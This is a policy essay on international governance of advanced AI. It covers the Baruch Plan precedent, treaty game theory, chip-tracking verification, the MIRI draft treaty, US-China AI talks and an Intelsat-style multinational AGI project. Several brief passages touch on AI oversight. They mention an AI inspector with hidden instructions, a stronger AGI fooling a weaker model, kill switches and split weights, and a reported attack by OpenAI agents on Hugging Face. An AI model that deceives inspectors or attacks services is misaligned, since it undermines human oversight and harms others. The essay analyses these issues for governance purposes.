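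Several historians doubt that either government meant to succeed. In July 1946 Truman told Baruch not to "throw away our gun" until the United States was sure that others could not arm. The American navy tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll the same month, and Truman signed the McMahon Act in August. Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko argue in *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* (2008) that after news of Soviet atomic spying broke early in 1946, Truman could not accept real international control and wanted terms that Stalin would refuse. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, and Holloway doubts that any version of the plan would have persuaded him to stop. Barton Bernstein concludes in *The Quest for Security* (1974) that neither side would take the risks the other required.

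Bernstein's reading seems the fairest. Acheson and Oppenheimer were sincere, but their sincerity would not have made the order of steps safe. A future AGI power that offered to share its technology once everyone else had stopped would be asking its rivals for the same kind of trust Baruch did, and they would be at their weakest when it was due to share.

### When an agreement enforces itself

No court can compel a great power to keep a treaty. Agreements between such states usually last because each side expects to go on dealing with the other and would lose by cheating. Suppose two states each gain a benefit b every year while both comply. If one cheats, it makes a one-off gain g, and from the next year the other stops cooperating. As in the model of preventive war, a state values each year at d times the year before, so the cheater loses bd + bd² + bd³ + ..., which equals b × d/(1 − d).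 It does better to comply as long as

g < b × d/(1 − d)

With d = 0.9 and b = 1, the limit is 9. A state would forgo a gain of 5, perhaps from a secret stock of chips that improved its cyberattacks, but not lasting dominance worth 50. Dominance also weakens the punishment, because a state that can dictate terms no longer needs the cooperation that others threaten to withdraw.

Slow detection lowers the limit further. If the other side took seven years instead of one to notice the cheating, the loss would be worth only about 4.8 today, so even the gain of 5 would make cheating tempting.

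Good inspection could save the agreement if it exposed a bid for dominance early enough for others to stop it. An 82% chance of stopping the bid would cut its expected gain from 50 to 9, and a higher chance should deter the attempt. The agreement could also survive if both governments came to fear the race itself. If avoiding the race were worth 6 a year to each of them, the limit would rise to 54, above the 50 expected from dominance, and neither would cheat.

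### What inspectors could check

Advanced AI needs specialised chips that few factories can make, much as bombs need uranium. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore recommends tracking chips from the factory onwards rather than relying on finding secret data centres. It assumes that well-resourced governments will try to cheat. Scher and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival.

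Locating the chips is the easiest task. Inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. Chips could later report their own location by answering signals from servers around the world. A reply that arrives within a thousandth of a second cannot have come from more than 150 kilometres away, since no signal travels faster than light. But each chip signs its replies with a secret key, and a government that extracted the key could fake the location.

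Checking what the chips are doing is harder. A data centre could keep a register of its work, and inspectors could rerun samples of that work in another centre that both sides trusted, though creating such a centre would be difficult. Scher and Thiergart find it more promising to limit the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast internal links but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link can carry answers to users, but not the much larger flow of data that groups must exchange to train a big model together. Inspectors would need to examine the cables, but they would not need access to the code.

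Two other methods would reveal even less. A secure processor attached to each chip could record its activity and destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. One version might take less than two years to design and test, and engineers could add it to existing chips. Governments could also examine each other's models inside protected hardware that runs only code both have approved, so neither sees the other's secrets. However, current hardware may not withstand an attack by a determined state, and tests are still poor at establishing whether a model is safe.

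Scher and Thiergart conclude that verifying many kinds of agreement is probably feasible even at short notice, given enough political will, but most of the technical methods need years of development. Until those methods exist, inspectors would need more physical access to compensate, which governments with secrets are especially reluctant to grant. Advances in training across several sites will add to the work of verification, because a party that cheats might combine many data centres of 5,000 chips each.

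### Before anyone leads clearly

When two states are close in AI capability, each might lose a race if they don't agree to a treaty. Neither has reason to accept worse terms than the other, and neither has AI advanced enough to defeat inspections. Nuclear arms control fits this pattern. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to no limits on long-range missiles during the American nuclear monopoly or the long American lead after it. They signed their first, SALT I, in 1972, when the Soviet Union had caught up in the number of launchers and satellites could count silos.

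In November 2025, MIRI published a detailed draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would have the United States and China lead a worldwide halt before AI systems can automate AI research. The halt would last until researchers knew how to build superintelligence safely, which could take decades. People could still use existing AI.

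The draft would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, the individual calculations chips perform. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that number. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Nobody could keep more than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, sixteen would need roughly two years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

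Larger hidden stocks would be a serious problem. If inspectors missed 1% of the 660,000 smuggled chips in Epoch AI's middle estimate for China, those 6,600 chips could perform as many operations as the upper limit allows in less than two days, and two hundred times as many in a year. Scher and colleagues propose finding such chips through intelligence agencies, records of electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. They would also restrict research into better algorithms, which let a small training run achieve what once took a large one. Inspectors would have to enforce this restriction mainly by interviewing researchers, because work on algorithms requires very little equipment.

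Washington and Beijing would have most of the power. They would be the first members of an Executive Council that governs the treaty, and each could verify compliance by its own means. Scher and colleagues want few governments on the council so that it can change the rules quickly. They expect it might admit states with particular leverage over AI, which could mean a seat for the Netherlands. Other countries would join in return for security and access to permitted AI, or under pressure from sanctions, and the coalition could disrupt a forbidden project if necessary. Two states acting together would therefore have go-it-alone power over a country like Indonesia. A council of two would in effect give each member the kind of veto that Baruch tried to take from the great powers.

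The draft asks most of the country that is ahead. Scher and colleagues admit that it would give up the American lead, delay some beneficial uses of AI and risk leaking secrets to inspectors. They argue that the danger justifies this, because even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. A government that agrees should want the treaty whether or not it is ahead, but one that disagrees will think the treaty gives away a lead for nothing. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their plan does not yet exist.

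In a chapter of Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Unlike nuclear plants, which are distinctive and serve few purposes, military and civilian AI are often identical and found throughout an economy, so checking for the military kind would expose a country's commercial and military secrets. They suggest a less demanding arrangement, an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognisable, for example through watermarks, separate hardware or particular safety protocols. Companies would join because governments might pay more for compliant products, help with the cost of compliance and exclude everyone else from lucrative markets.

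The cartel would be easier to start than a universal treaty, but its labels might not reliably show how a model is used. The Pentagon used Claude, a commercial model, to support operations in Iran, and a government can likewise put an unmarked civilian model to military use. A cartel also needs several members that can punish any defector among them by shutting it out of their markets. If a single AGI power were at its centre, the cartel would become a way for that power to license everyone else.

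The two governments may not agree that they are close in AI capability. Public measurements suggest an American lead of four to eight months, but Trump told reporters in September 2026 that it was "at least a year, maybe a year and a half". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* also quotes his conclusion: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

### While one state is pulling ahead

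A state that is clearly pulling ahead has a good alternative to a treaty. Scher and Thiergart point out that if export controls and very strong security preserved its lead, the United States could govern frontier AI through domestic law, at least for a while. A state that is behind can steal, sabotage, hold back supplies such as rare earths or threaten war. It wants an agreement soon, and it has less to offer each year.

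The terms would therefore probably be unequal. In one future that Scher and Thiergart consider, China mainly monitors the United States and may receive some benefits. This makes sense if the only project near a dangerous threshold is American. China would get early warning of a bid for dominance and have less reason to attack on suspicion alone. The United States would lower the risk of sabotage without stopping work altogether. The United States would insist on monitoring methods that hide the code, since a leak of the weights could end its lead.

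Warning would help China only if it could still act on it. China would also need its benefits early and in a form it could keep, such as chips on its own territory, because the United States could break a promise to share the wealth later, just as it could have broken Baruch's promise to destroy the bombs. The United States might well refuse to hand over anything that helped China catch up. There may be no bargain that satisfies both unless the United States seriously fears war or losing control of its own systems.

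A state with the means to pull ahead has accepted equality with a rival at least once. In 1921 the United States was building fifteen battleships and battlecruisers that would have given it perhaps the strongest fleet in the world. Its secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, offered to scrap them, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Britain and the United States equal tonnage in such ships and Japan three-fifths as much. Congress had not wanted to pay for the new fleet, so the United States gave up less than it appeared to.

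The technology also made that treaty fairly safe. A battleship took years to build and was hard to hide, so a cheater would gain little before the others responded. When Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave, the limits still had two years to run. By contrast, an AI project that had begun to speed up its own research might leave its rivals only a few weeks to respond.

### After one state has AGI

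If only one state has AGI, it needs a treaty less than any other state does. Its rivals can accept its lead, rely on nuclear weapons for protection if they have them, or keep working on AGI in secret. Secrecy would be difficult, because the AGI power could use its systems to study satellite images, electricity use, chip sales and intercepted messages. Its rivals could count its data centres but would struggle to find out what its newest model could do, or whether the AGI power was running a banned model under another name.

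A single AGI power would most want a treaty that imposes non-proliferation rules on everyone else. Other countries would agree not to train models above some limit and to let inspectors track their chips, and in return they would get access to the leader's AI. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty divides countries in a similar way, but it also includes a commitment to negotiate on disarmament, which a sole AGI power could leave out. The leader might open its own laboratories to inspection as a formality. Britain did something similar when it gave other navies the right to search British ships for slaves, since the Royal Navy carried out most of the searches under these agreements.

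These rules could last a long time. Suppose a smaller country receives a benefit of 1 a year from the treaty and would gain 50 from having its own AGI. If it expects the leader to catch and stop it nine times in ten, its expected gain from trying is 5, which is below the limit of 9, so it complies. Nothing similar protects the leader's promises, because nobody could stop it from breaking them or withdraw a benefit that it needed.

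Still, very strong states have failed to impose rules on determined governments. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006, despite American sanctions and threats. China would be far harder to coerce. Unless AGI had overcome China's nuclear deterrent, the leader would probably have to offer real concessions in exchange for Chinese compliance or tolerate a second AGI power.

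### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments are talking, but about much less than a halt or a cap. They held one round of AI talks in Geneva in 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, American security officials wanted those talks to manage specific risks, while China saw them more as a way to steady the whole relationship. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed to a dialogue between their governments during Trump's visit to China in May 2026.

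The first round of US-China AI talks took place in the United States in September. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes it as part of trade consultations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it, according to Taiwan's *United Daily News*. When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two leaders agreed to create a channel for AI incidents and to meet again on AI by November. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), and said both leaders had agreed on the term. But Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes the Chinese foreign ministry as saying only that it "respects the US side's wording".

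InfoCom noted that the announcement did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents would count, or what each side would have to tell the other. It is unclear, for instance, whether the United States would have had to report the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Three days after the summit, a Chinese spokesman said that his government would keep talking to Washington but wanted the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, according to Xinhua. A UN-centred system would be quite different from MIRI's two-member council.

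On 10 November Bessent said he expected the governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) adds that each side would be able to warn the other promptly of serious incidents. The *United Daily News* gave 27 November as the date of the officials' next round, eight days after the leaders met again in Shenzhen. By the time the leaders met, the dialogue had publicly produced a plan for a channel and a list of topics.

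After Shenzhen, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a person involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement issued after the talks included this agreement. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called in general terms for coordination on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control.

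Even a written pledge would be hard to verify. The two governments have not said what makes an operation "major", and an outsider cannot tell whether an officer weighed a machine's advice or just approved it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machines' advice unless governments define which decisions humans must make.

The US and China kept competing around the time of the summit. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. China threatened countermeasures, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough in Shenzhen. After the summit, Trump announced "joint guardrails" but said at the same press conference that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026,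 *Bessent*).

A channel can survive in such a climate because neither side gains much by abandoning it. It might also lead to further agreements. Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline in June 1963, banned most nuclear tests that August and limited their missiles in 1972. But they had come close to nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and no AI incident has yet frightened both governments as much.

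### Whether AGI could make promises believable

A government often has to reveal secrets to prove that it is keeping an agreement. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system trusted by both sides could inspect a country's models and report only whether the country had complied. The system might read the weights, the training records and the engineers' messages, and its memory could then be erased, unlike a human inspector's.

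If only one state had AGI, the two sides would find it hard to agree on an AI inspector. The rival could not be sure that a system built by the leader had no hidden instruction to overlook certain projects, and the leader would be unlikely to let a system built by the rival read its most valuable files. They might both trust an older, weaker model whose weights each had studied for years, but the leader's AGI might be able to fool it. Scher and Thiergart say that this kind of verification depends on favourable technical developments.

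They also propose designing AI systems that refuse to violate international agreements. A government whose laboratories and armed forces ran on such systems would have to break a treaty without their help. They think a few years of research would probably make this feasible for the systems of 2024, but for much more capable ones it may be as hard as the general problem of making AI reliably do what people intend. Outsiders would also have to check that the government had not retrained the systems or kept a copy without the rule.

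Even perfect inspection would show only that the leader was keeping its promise at the time. The leader could still expel the inspectors, as North Korea did in December 2002, and its rivals would know about the breach but could do little to stop it. To make its promises about the future believable, the leader would have to leave its rivals some power over it, for instance by continuing to depend on their chip factories after it had learned to build its own.

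## Putting the leading AI project under several governments

The leading country could give other states some power over AGI by sharing control of the project before it succeeds, while the country still needs its partners' chips, money and scientists. Several governments would own the project together and vote on what it builds, and each might hold part of the means to stop it. If the first AGI project became a world government in practice, as Forethought thinks it might, more than one country would at least have a say in it.

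### Four designs

The most detailed design is in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), unfinished research whose author expects its specifics to be mostly wrong. The nine founding members would be the countries of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, plus the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, which matter to the chip supply chain. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project. The project would hire one or more AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, to gain enough of a lead to slow down at dangerous moments.

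Members would replace the temporary charter within five years of building AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. Forethought reasons that people will design a better permanent arrangement after more thought and with AGI's help. However, the plan defines AGI as AI that does essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people, so the five years would start late. If AI had begun to improve itself quickly by then, one member might already be dominant when talks on the new arrangement began.

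In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and AI companies. It would begin with a pilot project, attract more investment if the pilot went well, absorb the remaining frontier projects and finally seek agreements with adversaries. Countries would join partly to get advanced chips. Belfield expects the largest training runs to cost more than almost any company can afford, and accepts that his case would be much weaker if progress stopped depending on huge data centres. Companies have since raised more money than he assumed they could, so they may need governments less than he expected.

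In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a stricter arrangement, a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban all other such work. The three researchers leave aside whether governments would agree to this.

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy combines such a consortium with the threat of sabotage that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction relies on. An international organisation would put most frontier computing power in a few secure facilities. At first, its central authority could make decisions that bind member governments, somewhat like that of the European Coal and Steel Community in the 1950s. Each participating state could also monitor the work and stop it, through shared off-switches or, in extreme cases, by intervening alone. France, Britain or the EU could start the coalition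 without waiting for the United States.

| Design | Members | Who decides | Computing power and weights | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought's coalition | Nine democracies, then others | Weighted votes, with 52% for the United States | Half the computing power in the United States; governments hold parts of the encrypted weights | Dividends, access to models and promises of sovereignty if they stop frontier training |
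| Belfield's partnership | The United States, allies and companies | American leadership | Shared facilities with extensive security | Later agreements with adversaries |
| Multinational AGI Consortium | Any state that signs | Members together | One highly secure project | A ban on rival projects |
| Multi-Sovereign strategy | Any willing state | A central authority, with each state able to intervene | A few secure sites with shared off-switches | Pressure to join, including declared thresholds for intervention |

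### How Intelsat began

Forethought based its design on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) traces Intelsat's origins to 1960, when the telephone company AT&T told American regulators that it planned its own satellite system, which would mainly have served rich countries. President Kennedy's administration wanted a system that also reached developing countries and gave the United States a victory in the space race. In August 1962 Congress provided for a private company, Comsat, to build a system with other nations. No foreign government had asked for this or taken part in any discussion of it.

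European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology. They negotiated as a bloc instead, and the Americans insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight. The interim agreement opened for signature on 20 August 1964, only two years after the American law.

Members owned the satellites in proportion to what they paid, and their votes matched their shares. The annex to the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966) gives the United States 61%, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each. New members could take at most 17% between them, and the founders' shares would shrink proportionally. The American share therefore could not fall below about 50.6% (83% of 61%).

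A simple majority settled ordinary matters, but fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets and the type of satellite, needed at least 12.5 percentage points beyond the largest member's vote. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 points between them, so the United States also needed some European support. For some of these decisions, the requirement fell to 8.5 points after sixty days without agreement. The United States could then proceed with the support of those three countries alone, so European governments could only delay it.

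Comsat managed the system and awarded contracts to the best bidders. When bids were equally good, it was supposed to spread the work among members according to their shares. Members could use the project's inventions in the satellite system without paying royalties.

### Why Washington gave up its majority

The 1964 agreement required the United States to call a conference on permanent rules, which opened in Washington in February 1969. The interim rules would last until new ones took effect, so the Americans could have kept their majority by letting the talks drag on. The talks took 27 months and made little progress until Japan and Australia proposed a compromise, but the United States accepted a 40% cap on its votes, however much it used the system. Intelsat also gained an assembly in which each country had one vote. According to the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International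 Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1981), the new rules took effect on 12 February 1973.

Abbott Washburn, who led the American delegation for the last part of the talks, explained the concession in Seavey's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985). Intelsat had grown to 69 members by the start of the talks and 79 by the end, and most wanted an international organisation instead of an American one. Comsat recognised that its share would fall anyway, because other countries' use of satellites was growing faster than America's. Washburn also recalled that Kennedy had meant to share the technology from the beginning. Comsat's chairman, General James McCormack, was unhappy, but Comsat got six more years as manager.

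The United States also kept power that did not depend on its votes, because it had the only rockets outside the Soviet Union that could launch such satellites. A 1965 presidential directive barred American launches of communications satellites that did not belong to Intelsat, and Europe had no suitable launcher until 1979. The United States did launch a Franco-German satellite in 1974, so it did not block every competitor. But its control over launches meant that it could give up its majority in 1971 without depending on the other members' goodwill.

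Intelsat is an encouraging precedent for a leader that expects to decline. Forethought reports that all sides expected the American technological lead to shrink. The Americans were willing to accept less influence later in return for control over the early choices, especially the type of satellite. Forethought admits that the United States might be less willing to make this trade if its dominance in AI were growing.

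### Counting the votes

Forethought's design allocates votes in proportion to shares. It gives the United States 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. It reserves 10% for countries that follow the project's basic rules and offers the remaining 23% to other countries, companies and individuals.

If every share carried a vote, the United States would have 52% of the votes and could win any simple-majority decision alone. A two-thirds majority is required for major decisions, such as when to release a model, what values to give it and which company should build it. The United States could veto these decisions, because everyone else combined would fall short of two-thirds. To pass one, it would need another 14.7 percentage points, and all eight of the other founders together could supply just enough.

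Companies and individuals, however, would get no votes. If they bought the entire 23%, only 77% of the shares would carry votes, and the American 52% would be 67.5% of the votes, enough for the United States to make even major decisions alone. Its partners could prevent this by insisting that major decisions need two-thirds of all shares, including those without votes.

The partners could also insist on a second rule from Forethought's proposal, which requires two-thirds of the founders to agree to major decisions. The United States would then need the support of at least five of the other eight founders, however many shares companies owned. The draft treaty attached to the proposal omits this rule, but the partners would have good reason to restore it because it is their best protection in the voting system.

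Forethought also wants each country's voting weight to be fixed. If votes followed population, a country could gain power after AGI by creating large numbers of digital citizens or using artificial wombs. If every country had one vote, people in about a hundred small countries would each have at least a hundred times as much voting power as an American. Fixed weights avoid both problems, but they could become badly out of date if they lasted for generations.

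### Who holds the machines

If the project built AGI and the United States then lost an important vote, the president could order soldiers into the data centres on American soil and tell the engineers to keep working. The other founding governments could declare this illegal, but their votes would have little effect unless they could make the seized machines useless or seriously harm American interests in some other way.

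Forethought proposes putting half the project's computing power in other founding countries and giving every founder's leadership access to a kill switch for the data centres. An ordinary switch is not enough, because soldiers could cut the cable before anyone used it. Chips that stop working unless the partners regularly renew their permission would be safer. Engineers would also have to make the chips very hard to alter, since a government that seized them could take them apart.

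A government could also trigger a kill switch by mistake or after being hacked. If each of nine governments had an independent 2% chance of doing so each year, the chance that at least one would do so that year would be about 17%. Requiring any two governments to act together would reduce this to about 1.3%. The United States would still have to stop seven of its eight partners from using the switch before it could seize the project without risking a shutdown.

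The model weights need separate protection, because anyone who copied them could run the model on chips outside the project, and the United States already has far more of these chips than anyone else. Forethought suggests encrypting the weights and distributing parts of them among the founders, so that nobody can read them unless two-thirds of the founders consent.

The designers can require this kind of consent with an established mathematical method. They choose a random polynomial of degree five whose value at zero is the encryption key, and give each of the nine governments a different point on its curve. Any six points are enough to calculate the key, but five reveal nothing about it, so no government could decrypt the weights without five others.

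This protects the weights in storage, but the project has to decrypt them inside its chips to run the model. A government that controlled the building might be able to copy them from there. Secure hardware could make that harder, but, like inspections under AI treaties, it might not withstand a determined state. Forethought recommends splitting the weights only "if technically feasible".

Even if the weights were perfectly protected, the leading country would still have people who know how to build another model. If most of the project's engineers worked for American companies, the United States might train a replacement within months, using chips it already had. Partners would therefore want their own engineers on every important team, and enough computing power at home to continue the project themselves. If the United States then seized the project, it would face a rival instead of gaining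 a monopoly. This would discourage a seizure, but only as long as the two sides stayed close in capability.

The Multi-Sovereign strategy relies less on the organisation's own safeguards, because each state keeps the ability to sabotage a project that gets out of hand. That ability would be useful if the central authority tried to seize power, but it would also let nervous governments attack a project that had done nothing wrong.

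### What outsiders would receive

Most of the world's people would live outside the founding countries. Forethought concedes that this is unrepresentative and unjust, but thinks a small group may be the only feasible way to keep one country from making every decision. Its answer is benefit-sharing, or giving other states part of the income, access or technology that advanced AI yields. This would also give them less reason to steal the model weights or attack the project.

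To be in good standing, a non-member country would have to show that it had not trained a model using more than 10²⁷ operations without permission. It would also have to refrain from cyberattacks and other aggression against members. The training limit is a thousand times higher than the one in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. In return, the country would receive a share of profits, cheap but restricted access to models, the right to trade in AI products and a fair share of newly valuable resources. The project's members would also promise not to use AI to violate any country's sovereignty. Countries that broke the rules would lose all AI-related trade.

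Half the income from the reserved 10% of shares would go to countries in equal amounts, and half in proportion to population. Suppose the project earned and paid out $1 trillion in profit a year, and 180 countries with a total of 7 billion people qualified. A country of 10 million would receive about $349 million, or $35 a person. A country of 1.4 billion would receive about $10.3 billion, but only $7 a person. These payments would not replace many lost wages, but they would matter a great deal if AGI took over most of the world's work and profits rose fiftyfold.

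The promise is weak because members would decide by a two-thirds vote whether a non-member was in good standing. A country could give up its own frontier projects, rely on the dividends for ten years, and then lose them in a vote it had no part in. An independent tribunal would be fairer, though members that no longer needed anyone's consent could ignore its rulings.

Outsiders would do better to take some of the benefits early, in forms that members can't easily withdraw. These might be data centres on their own soil, usable copies of models that are good at defending computer networks, or money that the project pays in before it has AGI. A nuclear-armed state also has its arsenal to protect it, unless AI has overcome nuclear deterrence. A country without such protection would have to hope that members restrained one another. Nine governments are less likely than one to decide on an invasion,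 but only if it needs the consent of several of them, which depends on the founders' voting rule and the off-switches.

### Whether it would be slow, leaky or frightening

Several governments may take too long to agree. Agreeing on Intelsat took two years, which was quick by diplomatic standards but is six times as long as a four-month lead in AI. It was quick partly because the Europeans had no alternative, whereas America's allies now control essential parts of the chip supply chain and could hold out for better terms. To reduce bureaucracy, Forethought proposes letting the United States make day-to-day decisions. Partners could also negotiate much of the text before a crisis. A project combining the main democratic developers might gain a longer lead, which would leave more time for votes. But if China stayed only months behind, members would face the same pressure to hurry that companies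 face now.

Involving more governments would also give spies more targets. Klaus Fuchs, who spied for the Soviet Union, reached Los Alamos as part of the British team, and eight more governments could bring in many more people like him. The Five Eyes countries have long experience of sharing secrets, and splitting the encryption key would prevent any single traitor from decrypting stored weights. But partners could not have equal control unless some of their own people understood how the system worked, so an alliance that wanted the best possible secrecy would have to limit that knowledge to one member and give up equal control.

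The objection that the project excludes China is harder to answer. Forethought cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of respondents approved of government by a strong leader or by the armed forces, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project. Forethought concludes that a worldwide democracy might increase the risk of authoritarian rule, though 31% is also worrying. China could join later as an ordinary member, and Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join.

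Intelsat is a small precedent for China joining such a project. Taiwan's government left in December 1976, and the People's Republic of China joined the following August, according to the United Nations record. But Intelsat only required China to share a telephone network, while the AGI project would require it to stop training frontier models independently while the United States held a majority of the votes. The Soviet Union refused to join even Intelsat and set up a rival, Intersputnik, which remained small. A Chinese rival to the AGI project would start much closer to the leader than Intersputnik did to Intelsat.

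China might also fear the coalition more than it would fear the United States alone. The project would unite most of the chip supply chain, and members could refuse to sell chips or machines to countries that did not accept its rules. That could make China more willing to sabotage the project before it succeeded. But China might find promises of restraint more believable if the United States needed the consent of five other governments to use the project's systems against it. The project would need to let China verify this rule, perhaps by admitting Chinese observers to the rooms where partners hold their keys. The United States would probably find that very hard to accept.

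### Why the front-runner might agree

American leaders may see no reason to share a project they expect to finish alone. Forethought replies that partners could offer money, skilled people and priority in chip supply. It expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if present trends continue. If the other founders paid 15% of that, the United States would save $150 billion. Even so, an American government that expected AGI to bring lasting dominance might well prefer to pay the full cost itself.

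Partners could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment, supply China instead, close their markets or start a rival project. Forethought even mentions cyberattacks and war. It accepts that many of these threats seem unlikely today, but thinks they would become more plausible if governments came to believe that AGI was near and could leave them powerless. Forethought considers an international project more likely in that case, but the same belief would also raise the value of keeping the project national.

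Five of the nine proposed founders (the United States, Britain, Australia, Japan and South Korea) already cooperate on the inputs to AI through Pax Silica, though membership gives the other four no vote on what American companies build. The United States invited partners into Intelsat because it wanted international prestige, needed ground stations abroad and depended on an international body for radio frequencies. It might share an AGI project for similar reasons if chips remained scarce and its lead looked temporary. Its partners would then need to insist on holding real keys and off-switches from the start, because an American majority shareholder would have little reason to hand them over later.
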